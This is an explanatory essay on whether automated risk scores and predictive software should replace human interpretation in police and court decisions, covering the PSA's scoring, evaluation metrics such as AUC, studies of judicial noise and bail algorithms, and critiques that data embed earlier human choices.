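# Should automated systems replace human interpretation in court and police decisions?

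## What police and courts have automated so far

Police forces and courts now use software in decisions that officers and judges used to make unaided. A program may forecast which streets will have burglaries this week, or turn a criminal record into a number that a judge reads before deciding whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Researchers disagree about how far this should go. They disagree most deeply about whether machines should take over any interpretation, which means deciding what a record, a fact or a rule means in a particular case.

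### The tools and the decisions they enter

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. PredPol, a commercial product later renamed Geolitica, used the location, time and type of past incidents to mark small boxes on a map where crime was likely during a given day or shift, so that commanders could send patrols there. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026), one entry in a country-by-country atlas, reports that about 38% of major US police departments use or pilot such systems.

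Other programs made predictions about individuals. Chicago's police department scored people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The department scored everyone arrested in the four years before it built the model, whether or not they had a history of violence. The inputs included age at the latest arrest, narcotics arrests, gang affiliation and having been shot before. Chicago ended the program in November 2019, partly because the scores were unreliable, and Los Angeles shut down its list of "chronic offenders" after an audit the same year.

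Face matching software identifies people rather than making forecasts. It converts a face into a numerical template and compares it with templates of stored photographs. The FBI's system draws on more than 67 million arrest photos. Trained FBI examiners review the results, and the agency's policy forbids using a match as the only proof of identity. Local rules vary widely, however, and some agencies ban the technology outright.

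The main automated tool in the courts is the risk assessment instrument, a formula that uses recorded facts about a person to score the likelihood of a future event, such as missing a court date. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone before trial. They use COMPAS, a commercial product long disputed over racial fairness, in sentencing, bail and probation decisions. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which dates from the 1990s, guides sentencing, probation and treatment. Parole boards also use risk scores. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, every US state has some form of pretrial risk assessment, though the instrument varies by place.

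Police and courts have most recently adopted language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly for drafting and research. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from officers' body camera audio, and other products summarise briefs for judges.

Nobody has a full count of the automated systems that police and courts use. Taka, Lawal and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* that police forces often adopt such systems one force at a time. American data on adoption are also patchy.

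### Informing, recommending, deciding

Software can have three levels of influence over a decision. It can provide information, such as a crime map that a police commander uses as she sees fit. It can recommend an action, which a person accepts or rejects. Or it can make a decision that takes effect without anyone's approval.

*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND report (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), labels each kind of tool on a similar scale, though its lowest label, "decision support only", can also cover a recommendation. Crime forecasts get that lowest label. Pretrial scores, recidivism scores and sentencing recommendations are all labeled "human review required", which means that a person must approve any action before it happens. Researchers call this arrangement a human in the loop.

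Fingerprint matching, licence plate readers, warrant checks and court scheduling are among the systems labelled "fully automated", and the label partly applies to face recognition. In these cases, only an identification or a clerical task runs without a person. When a plate reader finds a match, an officer still has to decide whether to stop the car. No tool that scores people for bail or sentencing has the label. The labels describe the formal arrangement, and Warren and colleagues add that formally advisory scores often still shape the outcome.

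American courts use language models mostly as research aids. In a survey described in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, mostly for legal research. Fewer than 5% used one to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. These figures are based on the judges' own accounts.

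Estonia has a reputation for having gone much further, based on a report that its justice ministry rejects. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), and it still circulates. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that the Estonian public sector ever had such a project, or even the ambition.

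The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to €8,000. This procedure comes closer to deciding cases by machine than any bail or sentencing tool does. The creditor applies through a national online system, algorithms prepare a payment order from the information the parties supply, and the order counts as a judgment for purposes of enforcement. People at one county court still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the debtor. In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice put the payment order department's share of all civil cases at around half.

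The procedure has few steps and leaves officials little discretion, meaning room to choose among lawful options. Automation has gone furthest in procedures like this, where there is least to interpret. In 2020 Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, similarly thought a machine might handle some standard matters from beginning to end where the law leaves no discretion, with people handling disputes and appeals. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that American courts have also begun to try AI on debt collection, though judges and staff there say it is no replacement for human judgement.

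### How a score is made

The PSA is a good example because its makers publish the formula. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an organisation that supports courts using the instrument, lists nine factors in *How the PSA Works*, covering age, the current charge, pending charges, and past convictions, missed hearings and sentences to jail or prison. The PSA uses these to produce separate results for a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

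Tom, an invented defendant, is 22. Police arrest him for shoplifting while an older theft charge is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, no violent convictions, and has never served a sentence. Eight months ago he missed a hearing, and the court issued a warrant. He gets the following points under the weights in *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers.

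| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Software then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the third into a "violence flag", which is either present or absent. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, staff in most places only look up the facts, and the program does the sums. If the arrest had come just after Tom's 23rd birthday, his total for a new arrest would have been 5.

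Tom would get the same points if he had missed his hearing because his mother was in hospital. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to use only administrative data and to ignore whatever the person says in an interview. The missed hearing would count even if the court had later dismissed the case, but not if Tom had been in jail that day. According to a leaflet from the California Courts, the PSA also leaves out, among other things, employment, family status, home address, history of drug use, race and gender.

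People do some interpreting before the score is calculated. Each jurisdiction keeps its own list of offences that count as violent, and the manual covers doubtful entries at length, such as a conviction from another state that may or may not have involved violence. If staff still can't tell, they don't count the conviction as violent.

To turn a score of 4 out of 6 into a recommendation, local officials write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. The *PSA Scoring App* builds both the score and this matrix into the software. Because the matrix is a policy, two counties could make different recommendations for Tom from the same score without either making a statistical mistake. APPR says that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion, so the judge may depart from the recommendation, which researchers call an override.

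*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk scores in courts, traces the PSA's weights to logistic regression. In this method, which long predates the current wave of AI, a statistician finds the weight for each factor that best fits past cases with known outcomes. The PSA's designers apparently rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The company behind COMPAS discloses little, but attempts to reconstruct its formula suggest a similar weighted sum. The LSI-R's designers started from theory and earlier research rather than having a program learn the form of the equation from data.

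Machine learning, in which a program fits many candidate models and keeps the one with the smallest error, is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One likely reason is that a criminal record can be reduced to a few facts, whereas machine learning helps most with rich data such as images or text. In simulations it only sometimes outperforms the older formulas, and it is harder to explain to a defendant.

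### What the formula uses and what the judge sees

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the formula's and the judge's predictions in the same notation, which shows where they can differ. The machine predicts a future event, Y, from the recorded facts, X, alone, so its prediction is f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the judge sees but the system does not record, which other researchers call private information. The term ε is noise, meaning cues that sway the judge but have little or nothing to do with the outcome. In Tom's case, X is the table above, U includes his mother's illness, and ε includes the judge's tiredness at the end of a long list.

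U and noise are harder to separate in practice than in the notation. The paper gives expressions of remorse as an example of U and demeanour as an example of noise, yet a judge sees remorse largely through demeanour. People often disagree about whether a given cue belongs to U or to noise.

When judges sentence someone, they weigh retribution and deterrence as well as the risk that the person will reoffend, so a harsh sentence does not prove that the judge expected a new crime.

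Three questions follow from this framework: whether the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. An answer to one does not settle the next. A formula may predict fairly well and still do no better than an experienced judge. It may predict better than judges in a comparison on paper but change nothing in court because judges ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the sequence to the phases of a drug trial, where a compound that looks promising in early tests still has to improve patients' health.

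### How to tell whether a score predicts

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a very misleading measure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released defendants, 200 are later arrested again. An instrument flags 300 people as high risk, including 120 of those 200. It classifies 740 people correctly, or 74%, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would classify 80% correctly.

The false positive rate, which is the share of people who do not go on to the predicted event but were flagged anyway, is more telling. In the example, 180 of the 800 people who stayed free of arrest were flagged, so the rate is 22.5%. People arguing about these tools often confuse this with the share of flagged people who were never arrested again, which is 180 out of 300, or 60%. The false positive rate also depends on the threshold for "high risk". A lower threshold flags more people who would not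 be arrested, and a higher one misses more of those who will be. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about which error is worse, and that judgment can't be made from statistics alone.

Calibration is how closely an instrument's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated instrument gives a group of people a 10% risk, the predicted event should occur for about one in ten of them. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

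Most studies report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later experienced the predicted event had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

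Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. In pairs made up of one person for whom the predicted event occurred and one for whom it did not, these instruments rank roughly 27 to 36 pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. For nine instruments used at sentencing, the range was far wider, from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82, but it narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The scores carry information, but much less than someone reading a number on a court report may assume. Many of these figures are also based on new arrests or convictions, which are a proxy for actual offences.

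People who accept these numbers still disagree about what to do. Some would replace the human decision wherever a formula predicts better, because they think noise does more harm than U does good. Others would combine the two, with the formula weighing X consistently and the judge adding what the record lacks. Many critical criminologists, who study who defines crime and whose acts the police pursue, and many scholars of data would keep interpretation human. They argue that X is already the product of earlier human choices and that someone answerable for the decision must interpret it. The most radical position is that courts and police should stop predicting, because they should not act on a forecast of what a person may do.

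## The case for letting machines decide more

The argument for giving formulas more of these decisions began in psychology. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table gives each fact the same weight every time. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one defines a fair comparison, that had tried both methods on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

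*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, pooling 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that people judge best face to face. The average margin is modest, though, and in many studies the two methods were about equally accurate. Supporters would still use a formula in those cases, because it is cheaper and treats like cases alike.

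Meehl anticipated the objection that a formula can miss an unusual but decisive fact, and he supplied the standard example. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Tom's mother being in hospital is the same kind of exception. Meehl's followers accept that such exceptions exist, but reply that experts see them far too often, so that departing from the formula makes their predictions less accurate overall.

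### Why noise matters

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Noise* (2021). Bias is the average error in a set of judgements, and noise is their unwanted scatter. If error is measured by squaring each miss and taking the mean, the two simply add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20%, and the judges in a courthouse would estimate it at 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The bias is 5 points and the noise is 10, so the mean squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. Removing all the bias would reduce the error to 100, while removing all the noise would reduce it to 25, even though every judge's estimate would still be 5 points too high.

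*Noise* describes three kinds of inconsistency in judges' decisions. Level noise occurs because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise occurs because judges are harsh about different things, with one hard on drug offences and another on theft. Occasion noise occurs because the same judge may decide the same case differently on a different day. The book cites a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed on a prison sentence in only three of the cases.

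A conventional formula, unlike some language models, always gives the same output for the same input, so it has no noise of this kind. It can still be biased, in which case its errors fall on the same sort of person every time. Using the equation also requires a correct answer to measure errors against. Courts can observe whether a defendant missed a hearing, but nobody knows the correct prison sentence, so researchers can measure how much judges' sentences vary but not how far they are from correct. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein devote much of the book to making human judgement more orderly, and they do not ask courts to hand every decision to machines.

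### How judges decide without help

Anchoring is the tendency for a number to influence a later estimate even when the number carries no information. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested it on German legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). Participants rolled dice, which were loaded to total 3 or 9, to determine the prosecutor's demand and then sentenced a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments showing that judges and jurors are also prone to hindsight bias, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. Most of this evidence comes from short written cases, but archival studies have also found signs of anchoring in real sentences.

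Asylum decisions vary widely between judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%. When a court assigns cases at random, judges with large caseloads should see a similar mix of applicants, so a gap that wide must come mostly from the judges. Other research has found that asylum judges alternate between granting and refusing more often than chance would produce. Some may be committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely.

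A gap in leniency between judges doesn't prove that any of them predicted badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that two judges could agree on the risk and still decide differently, because the strict one may be more worried about releasing someone who goes on to offend, and the lenient one about jailing someone who would not have. Supporters of formulas answer that this choice between errors should be made once, in public, by setting a threshold, instead of depending, as it does now, on which judge is on duty.

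*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, is the most famous study in this field and one of the least reliable. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the judges had eaten. Journalists and textbook writers concluded that hungry judges deny parole.

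That conclusion holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with a string of refusals. Hunger may affect judges, but probably by much less than the published figure. The case for machines does not depend on this study, since there is better evidence for it.

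Some of the better evidence concerns how few facts judges use. Judges say they weigh many factors when setting bail, including the charge, criminal record, employment and local ties. But research from 1975, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a British experiment in 2001, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found that a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. The rule was non-compensatory, meaning one fact could settle the case regardless of the others. Dhami found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

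These results weaken the claim that a formula would replace rich, individual judgement, because the judges may have used little of it. They don't show that the judges were wrong, since simple rules can predict surprisingly well and a prosecutor's recommendation may already sum up much of the file.

### The magistrates of Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a legal settlement in 2019, a rule there has automatically released most people accused of misdemeanours, while magistrates hold hearings on the more serious ones. A magistrate can grant a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court that costs nothing up front, or demand a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before release. Across 22,361 decisions made from 2020 to 2025, the 21 magistrates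 in the study refused a personal bond 82.5% of the time.

For each magistrate, the team fitted decision trees, which sort cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age, pending charges and earlier warrants. Many different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the researchers kept all the trees that fit well. They set aside every case that none of a magistrate's trees in this group could predict, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

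That result depends heavily on the removal. Before the removal, the best tree matched 78% of decisions for the median magistrate and reached 85% for only four of the 21. For one magistrate, the figure rose from 66% to about 92% afterward. The researchers used a different program for each stage, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but removing the cases that no good tree can predict is bound to make the trees look more accurate.

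The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the discarded cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others the magistrate knew of charges or custody outside the county, or had heard details that the database lacks. Two men, for example, faced the same charge of family assault. According to the magistrate's notes, one had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first got a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise in the data, although for the magistrate it was private and highly relevant information.

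The magistrates also followed different rules from one another. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of them. Decision trees fitted to one magistrate's rulings usually predicted another's poorly. The trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or under.

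When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate agreed with their own earlier ruling about 76% of the time, and two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Two magistrates who ignored the facts and each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the paper oversimplifies when it calls 55% close to random guessing. A figure as low as 55% suggests either that some magistrates grant personal bonds far more often than others or that the way the researchers drew their sample affected the result.

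Manchanda and colleagues say they don't want to replace judges, but their findings help those who do. If 21 people already apply their own unwritten formulas, one published formula would at least treat defendants alike in cases that depend on recorded facts.

### Testing an algorithm against New York's judges

None of this shows that a machine would do better. In the most influential attempt to find out, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used bail cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict a defendant's behaviour after release, using only information the judge had at the hearing. The algorithm uses gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

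Bail is a suitable case because the law mostly limits judges to considering the risk that the defendant will not return to court. This reduces what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem, which arises when a decision also serves aims other than preventing the predicted event, as sentencing does.

Another obstacle is that the records are incomplete. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named this obstacle, stresses that the people whose outcomes we see are not a random sample, because a judge chose to release them.

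Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 70, of whom 14, or 20%, miss court. An analyst might assume that the other 30 would have missed court at the same rate, adding six missed hearings. But perhaps the judge jailed those 30 because of something she noticed in court, and half of them would have missed their hearings, adding 15. The analyst's assumption would then make the algorithm look better than it is, because it leaves out what the judge noticed.

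Kleinberg and colleagues get around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so both groups of judges started with similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm "jail" the riskiest until the release rate matched that of the strict judges. The invented figures below show how this method, called contraction, works for every 100 defendants.

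| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 18 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails ten more | 80 | 12 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 15 |

In this example, the algorithm jails as many people as the strict judges do and has three fewer missed hearings. The analyst never has to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved if released. However, the algorithm starts with people whom a lenient judge has already agreed to release, so the better result in the table comes from a lenient judge followed by an algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and says the result shows that algorithms can outperform some judges.

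In a simulation where the algorithm made all the release decisions, crime fell by up to 24.7% when the algorithm jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did. When it kept crime at the same level instead, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people, or as few as 581 for every 1,000 the judges jailed. Both percentages are relative to the judges' results, and "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court rather than offences such as robbery. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

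To get these totals, the researchers had to assign outcomes to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, although no outcome data exist for those people. They tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges' private information mattered, which is reasonable but is one reason for the words "up to". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if judges act on facts that the record lacks, even more data can generally narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range. Getting a single number requires assuming that released and jailed people with the same record are alike, which defenders of human judgement deny.

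The pattern of the judges' decisions is harder to dismiss. Judges released defendants whose predicted risk was 75% almost as often as those whose risk was 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave heavy weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

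In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Sunstein calls this "current offense bias". He relates it to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The charge comes to mind easily because it is the most vivid detail in the file. Sunstein argues that critics who worry about biased algorithms have overlooked how well a carefully designed algorithm can avoid human biases. He adds that designers can also exclude race or set limits on racial disparity.

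Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. The model reproduced the judges' habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. This is perhaps the best evidence that noise matters in bail decisions. It suggests that the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from any useful private information they had.

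Supporters cite racial disparities as another reason to distrust unaided judges. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) also uses random assignment in New York, this time to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among Black and white defendants. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of release decisions, meaning that judges treated Black and white defendants differently even when their potential for misconduct was the same. A formula can have a disparate impact too, and researchers can test for it in the same way.

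### Judges' mistakes and judges' preferences

A judge could object that the researchers have misread her aims, because she puts more weight on keeping young people out of jail, or that she knows things about a defendant that the data omit. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research group that works on crime policy, therefore counts a decision as a systematic prediction mistake only if it meets two conditions. The judge must have misjudged how likely a group of defendants with certain recorded characteristics is to miss court, and her own preferences about who should get bail must not explain the decision.

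The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for such mistakes in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) and applied it to the same New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. Roughly, the test counts a judge as mistaken only if no consistent view of which error is worse, combined with accurate use of any private information, could explain the judge's pattern of releases. The analyst still has to specify which recorded characteristics may legitimately affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. The others may have predicted well, or they may have made mistakes that the test cannot distinguish from preferences.

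Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that his results on replacing judges are more mixed. Using an algorithm only where judges made systematic mistakes did better than leaving every decision to judges. When the algorithm replaced judges in every decision, the result depended on how policymakers weighed unnecessary detention against missed hearings. The evidence is therefore stronger for handing over some decisions than for handing over all of them.

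### Beyond bail

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues explain in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) why bail is a favourable case for automation. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Other decisions depend on what the action will change, which a forecast can't supply. A better forecast helps more when a decision is closer to the umbrella case.

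Even bail doesn't fit this model perfectly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge also sets an amount, which the defendant may be unable to pay, and that having money at stake gives him a reason to come back. The decision therefore changes the behaviour that the algorithm is supposed to forecast. Sentencing fits even less well, because a prison term may alter what an offender does years later, and because judges are supposed to consider what he deserves, which even an excellent forecast of reoffending can't settle.

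Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated full compliance with a Virginia sentencing tool that recommends keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. This is roughly what the legislature wanted, but whether it is an improvement depends on one's values. The simulation assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

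Success with a purpose-built algorithm does not show that the tools courts already use would do as well. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' decisions about cash bail and found that the PSA had a higher false positive rate for new offences, so always following it would have required cash from more people who were not going to reoffend. The New York results also all come from simulations in which the algorithm's choice automatically takes effect. Trials in which real judges received a score have found much smaller effects.

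### Inspecting a formula

Manchanda and colleagues set out another argument for formulas, which would hold even if formulas predicted no better than judges do. People can inspect and correct a formula, which they can't do with a judge's mind. If a formula is public, a defence lawyer can see which facts count and by how much. Researchers can run it on thousands of past cases and check whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. If they find a fault, officials can change a weight, and the change applies in every courtroom the next morning. With a judge, a defendant's main remedy is to appeal, and appeal courts usually defer to decisions of this kind.

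Anyone can change the age entered for Tom and see that being under 23 adds two points to his score, but his bail hearing can't be rerun with a slightly older Tom and the same judge in the same mood. Asking the judge for her reasons is of limited help, because judges who list many factors often turn out to have used only two.

Still, written reasons have some value. In Harris County, the magistrates' notes allowed the researchers to make sense of decisions that no good decision tree could predict. Inspecting the formula also doesn't reveal whether its inputs are true. Manchanda and colleagues describe errors in criminal justice records as pervasive, which is one reason they want a person available whenever the formula or its data are wrong.

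The argument also covers only formulas that people can read, which excludes COMPAS, because its owner keeps the details secret. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around the way people think, describes a better model for predicting missed court dates, called select-regress-and-round. A statistician picks a few useful facts, fits a regression and rounds the weights, so that a judge can add up the score in her head. The PSA's designers seem to have fitted and rounded their weights in much the same way.

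The algorithm behind the New York results is much harder to read because each prediction combines many decision trees. Supporters who want both the simulated gains and full transparency are therefore relying on two different kinds of algorithm. Choosing the readable kind may not reduce accuracy much, since complex methods have a mixed record in predicting crime. If a court chose the boosted trees, a defendant could no longer check his score by hand, but an expert with access to the program could still change one fact at a time and see how the prediction changed.

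## The case that data do not speak for themselves

Critics of automation argue that police officers, clerks and legislators have already done a great deal of interpreting before a criminal record reaches a program. Even a defence lawyer who can read every weight in the program's formula still has to rely on the facts that go into it.

### The end of theory

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, put the opposing view most bluntly in "The End of Theory" (2008). Scientists usually propose an explanation and then test it. Anderson thought very large data sets had made this unnecessary, because computers could find patterns nobody had thought to look for. He wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". His example was Google, which could rank web pages by counting the links to them, without any theory of why people link.

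Critics replied to Anderson's essay within days. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, said the essay was a new low for a magazine already unreliable on technology. Anderson had meant to provoke, and few researchers hold his view in that form. The economists who tested an algorithm against New York's bail judges did not share it. They worried at length about which outcomes were missing from their data and why.

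A milder version is common, though. Eric Siegel, a writer on predictive analytics, says that people in his field often don't care what causes what, because they aim to predict the world more than to understand it. Someone who only wants to know whether a defendant will come back to court can reasonably take that attitude. Critics also have to answer this milder version.

### Someone chose what to record

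Much of the reply comes from data studies, the study of how people make, classify and use data. *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) argues that all researchers interpret their data. People decide what to measure, and they "clean" the results by choosing which attributes to count and which to ignore. A bigger data set doesn't remove these choices, and it offers more chances to find a meaningless pattern. One analyst showed that changes in the American stock market correlated strongly with butter production in Bangladesh.

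In their introduction to Gitelman's *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that even collecting data requires interpretation, because someone must first decide what counts as data. They compare this with photography. Light makes the image, but the photographer chooses where to stand and what to leave out of the frame. Suppose a man shoves his brother during an argument in their kitchen. One officer might record an assault, another a domestic incident, and a third nothing at all. A program that later analyzes the database can use only what the officer recorded.

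*Principle: Consider Context*, a chapter of Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020), shows how badly data can mislead when read without context. In 2014, after Boko Haram abducted 276 young women from a school in Nigeria, the news site FiveThirtyEight published charts showing soaring kidnappings there, with more than 3,608 young women taken in 2013. It had to retract the story because its source, a database built from news reports, had counted many reports of the same kidnapping as separate kidnappings.

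The other example concerns American colleges, which must by law publish the number of sexual assaults reported on campus. Three journalism students noticed that Williams College, which is small and rural, seemed to have a very high rate, while Boston University had strikingly few cases for its size. They compared the figures with anonymous surveys and interviewed survivors. They found that many colleges with high numbers gave survivors more support, so more people came forward. A parent who took the official figures at face value could easily have picked the worse college. As D'Ignazio told MIT News, there are always people and institutions speaking for the data, and they have their own agendas.

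Building the software involves the same kind of choice. Bennett Moses and Chan (2014) point out in *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions* that machine learning needs people to pick the method, the data set, the size of the training sample and the tests that the result must pass. It also needs an inductive bias, which is an assumption about how to extend a pattern to cases the program hasn't seen, such as a preference for simpler rules. Without one, the program couldn't make any prediction about a new defendant. Having data on everybody in a group doesn't help if it is the wrong group. A complete file on Australia's prisoners, for example, would describe people whom the courts had sent to prison, who may differ a lot from people who commit crimes.

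All this refutes Anderson, but it is a weaker objection to the formulas that courts use. The students responded to the misleading figures by finding better ones. Bennett Moses and Chan accept that the probability of a missed hearing or a new offence can usefully inform decisions on bail and parole, provided that someone tests the predictions on new cases and understands their limits. They also cite a contest to predict whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse rulings. Simple decision trees were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for leading lawyers and law professors. The trees and the experts did about equally well at predicting individual justices' votes. People had to code each case before the trees could use it, which supports the critics, but the trees still did at least as well as the experts.

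### Whose crimes are in the record

Critical criminologists add that the choices behind police and court records are political. Legislators decide which harmful acts are crimes, and police and prosecutors decide which crimes to pursue, since they never have the staff to pursue them all. The criminologist Aleš Završnik contrasts street offences with the conduct of hedge funds that traded in packaged subprime mortgages. That trade helped wipe out the savings of much of the population, yet it was seen as bad luck. Crime forecasting software could not detect the difference because it learns from the offences that police record, which include far more burglaries than frauds of this kind.

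The PSA, which gave Tom 7 points for a new arrest, has the same limit. A banker of 50 with no convictions and no other pending charges, accused of a fraud that emptied thousands of pensions, would get no points. That may be a sound forecast, since he may well stay out of trouble before trial and come to court. But a reader who took the two scores as a measure of how dangerous each man is to other people would be badly misled.

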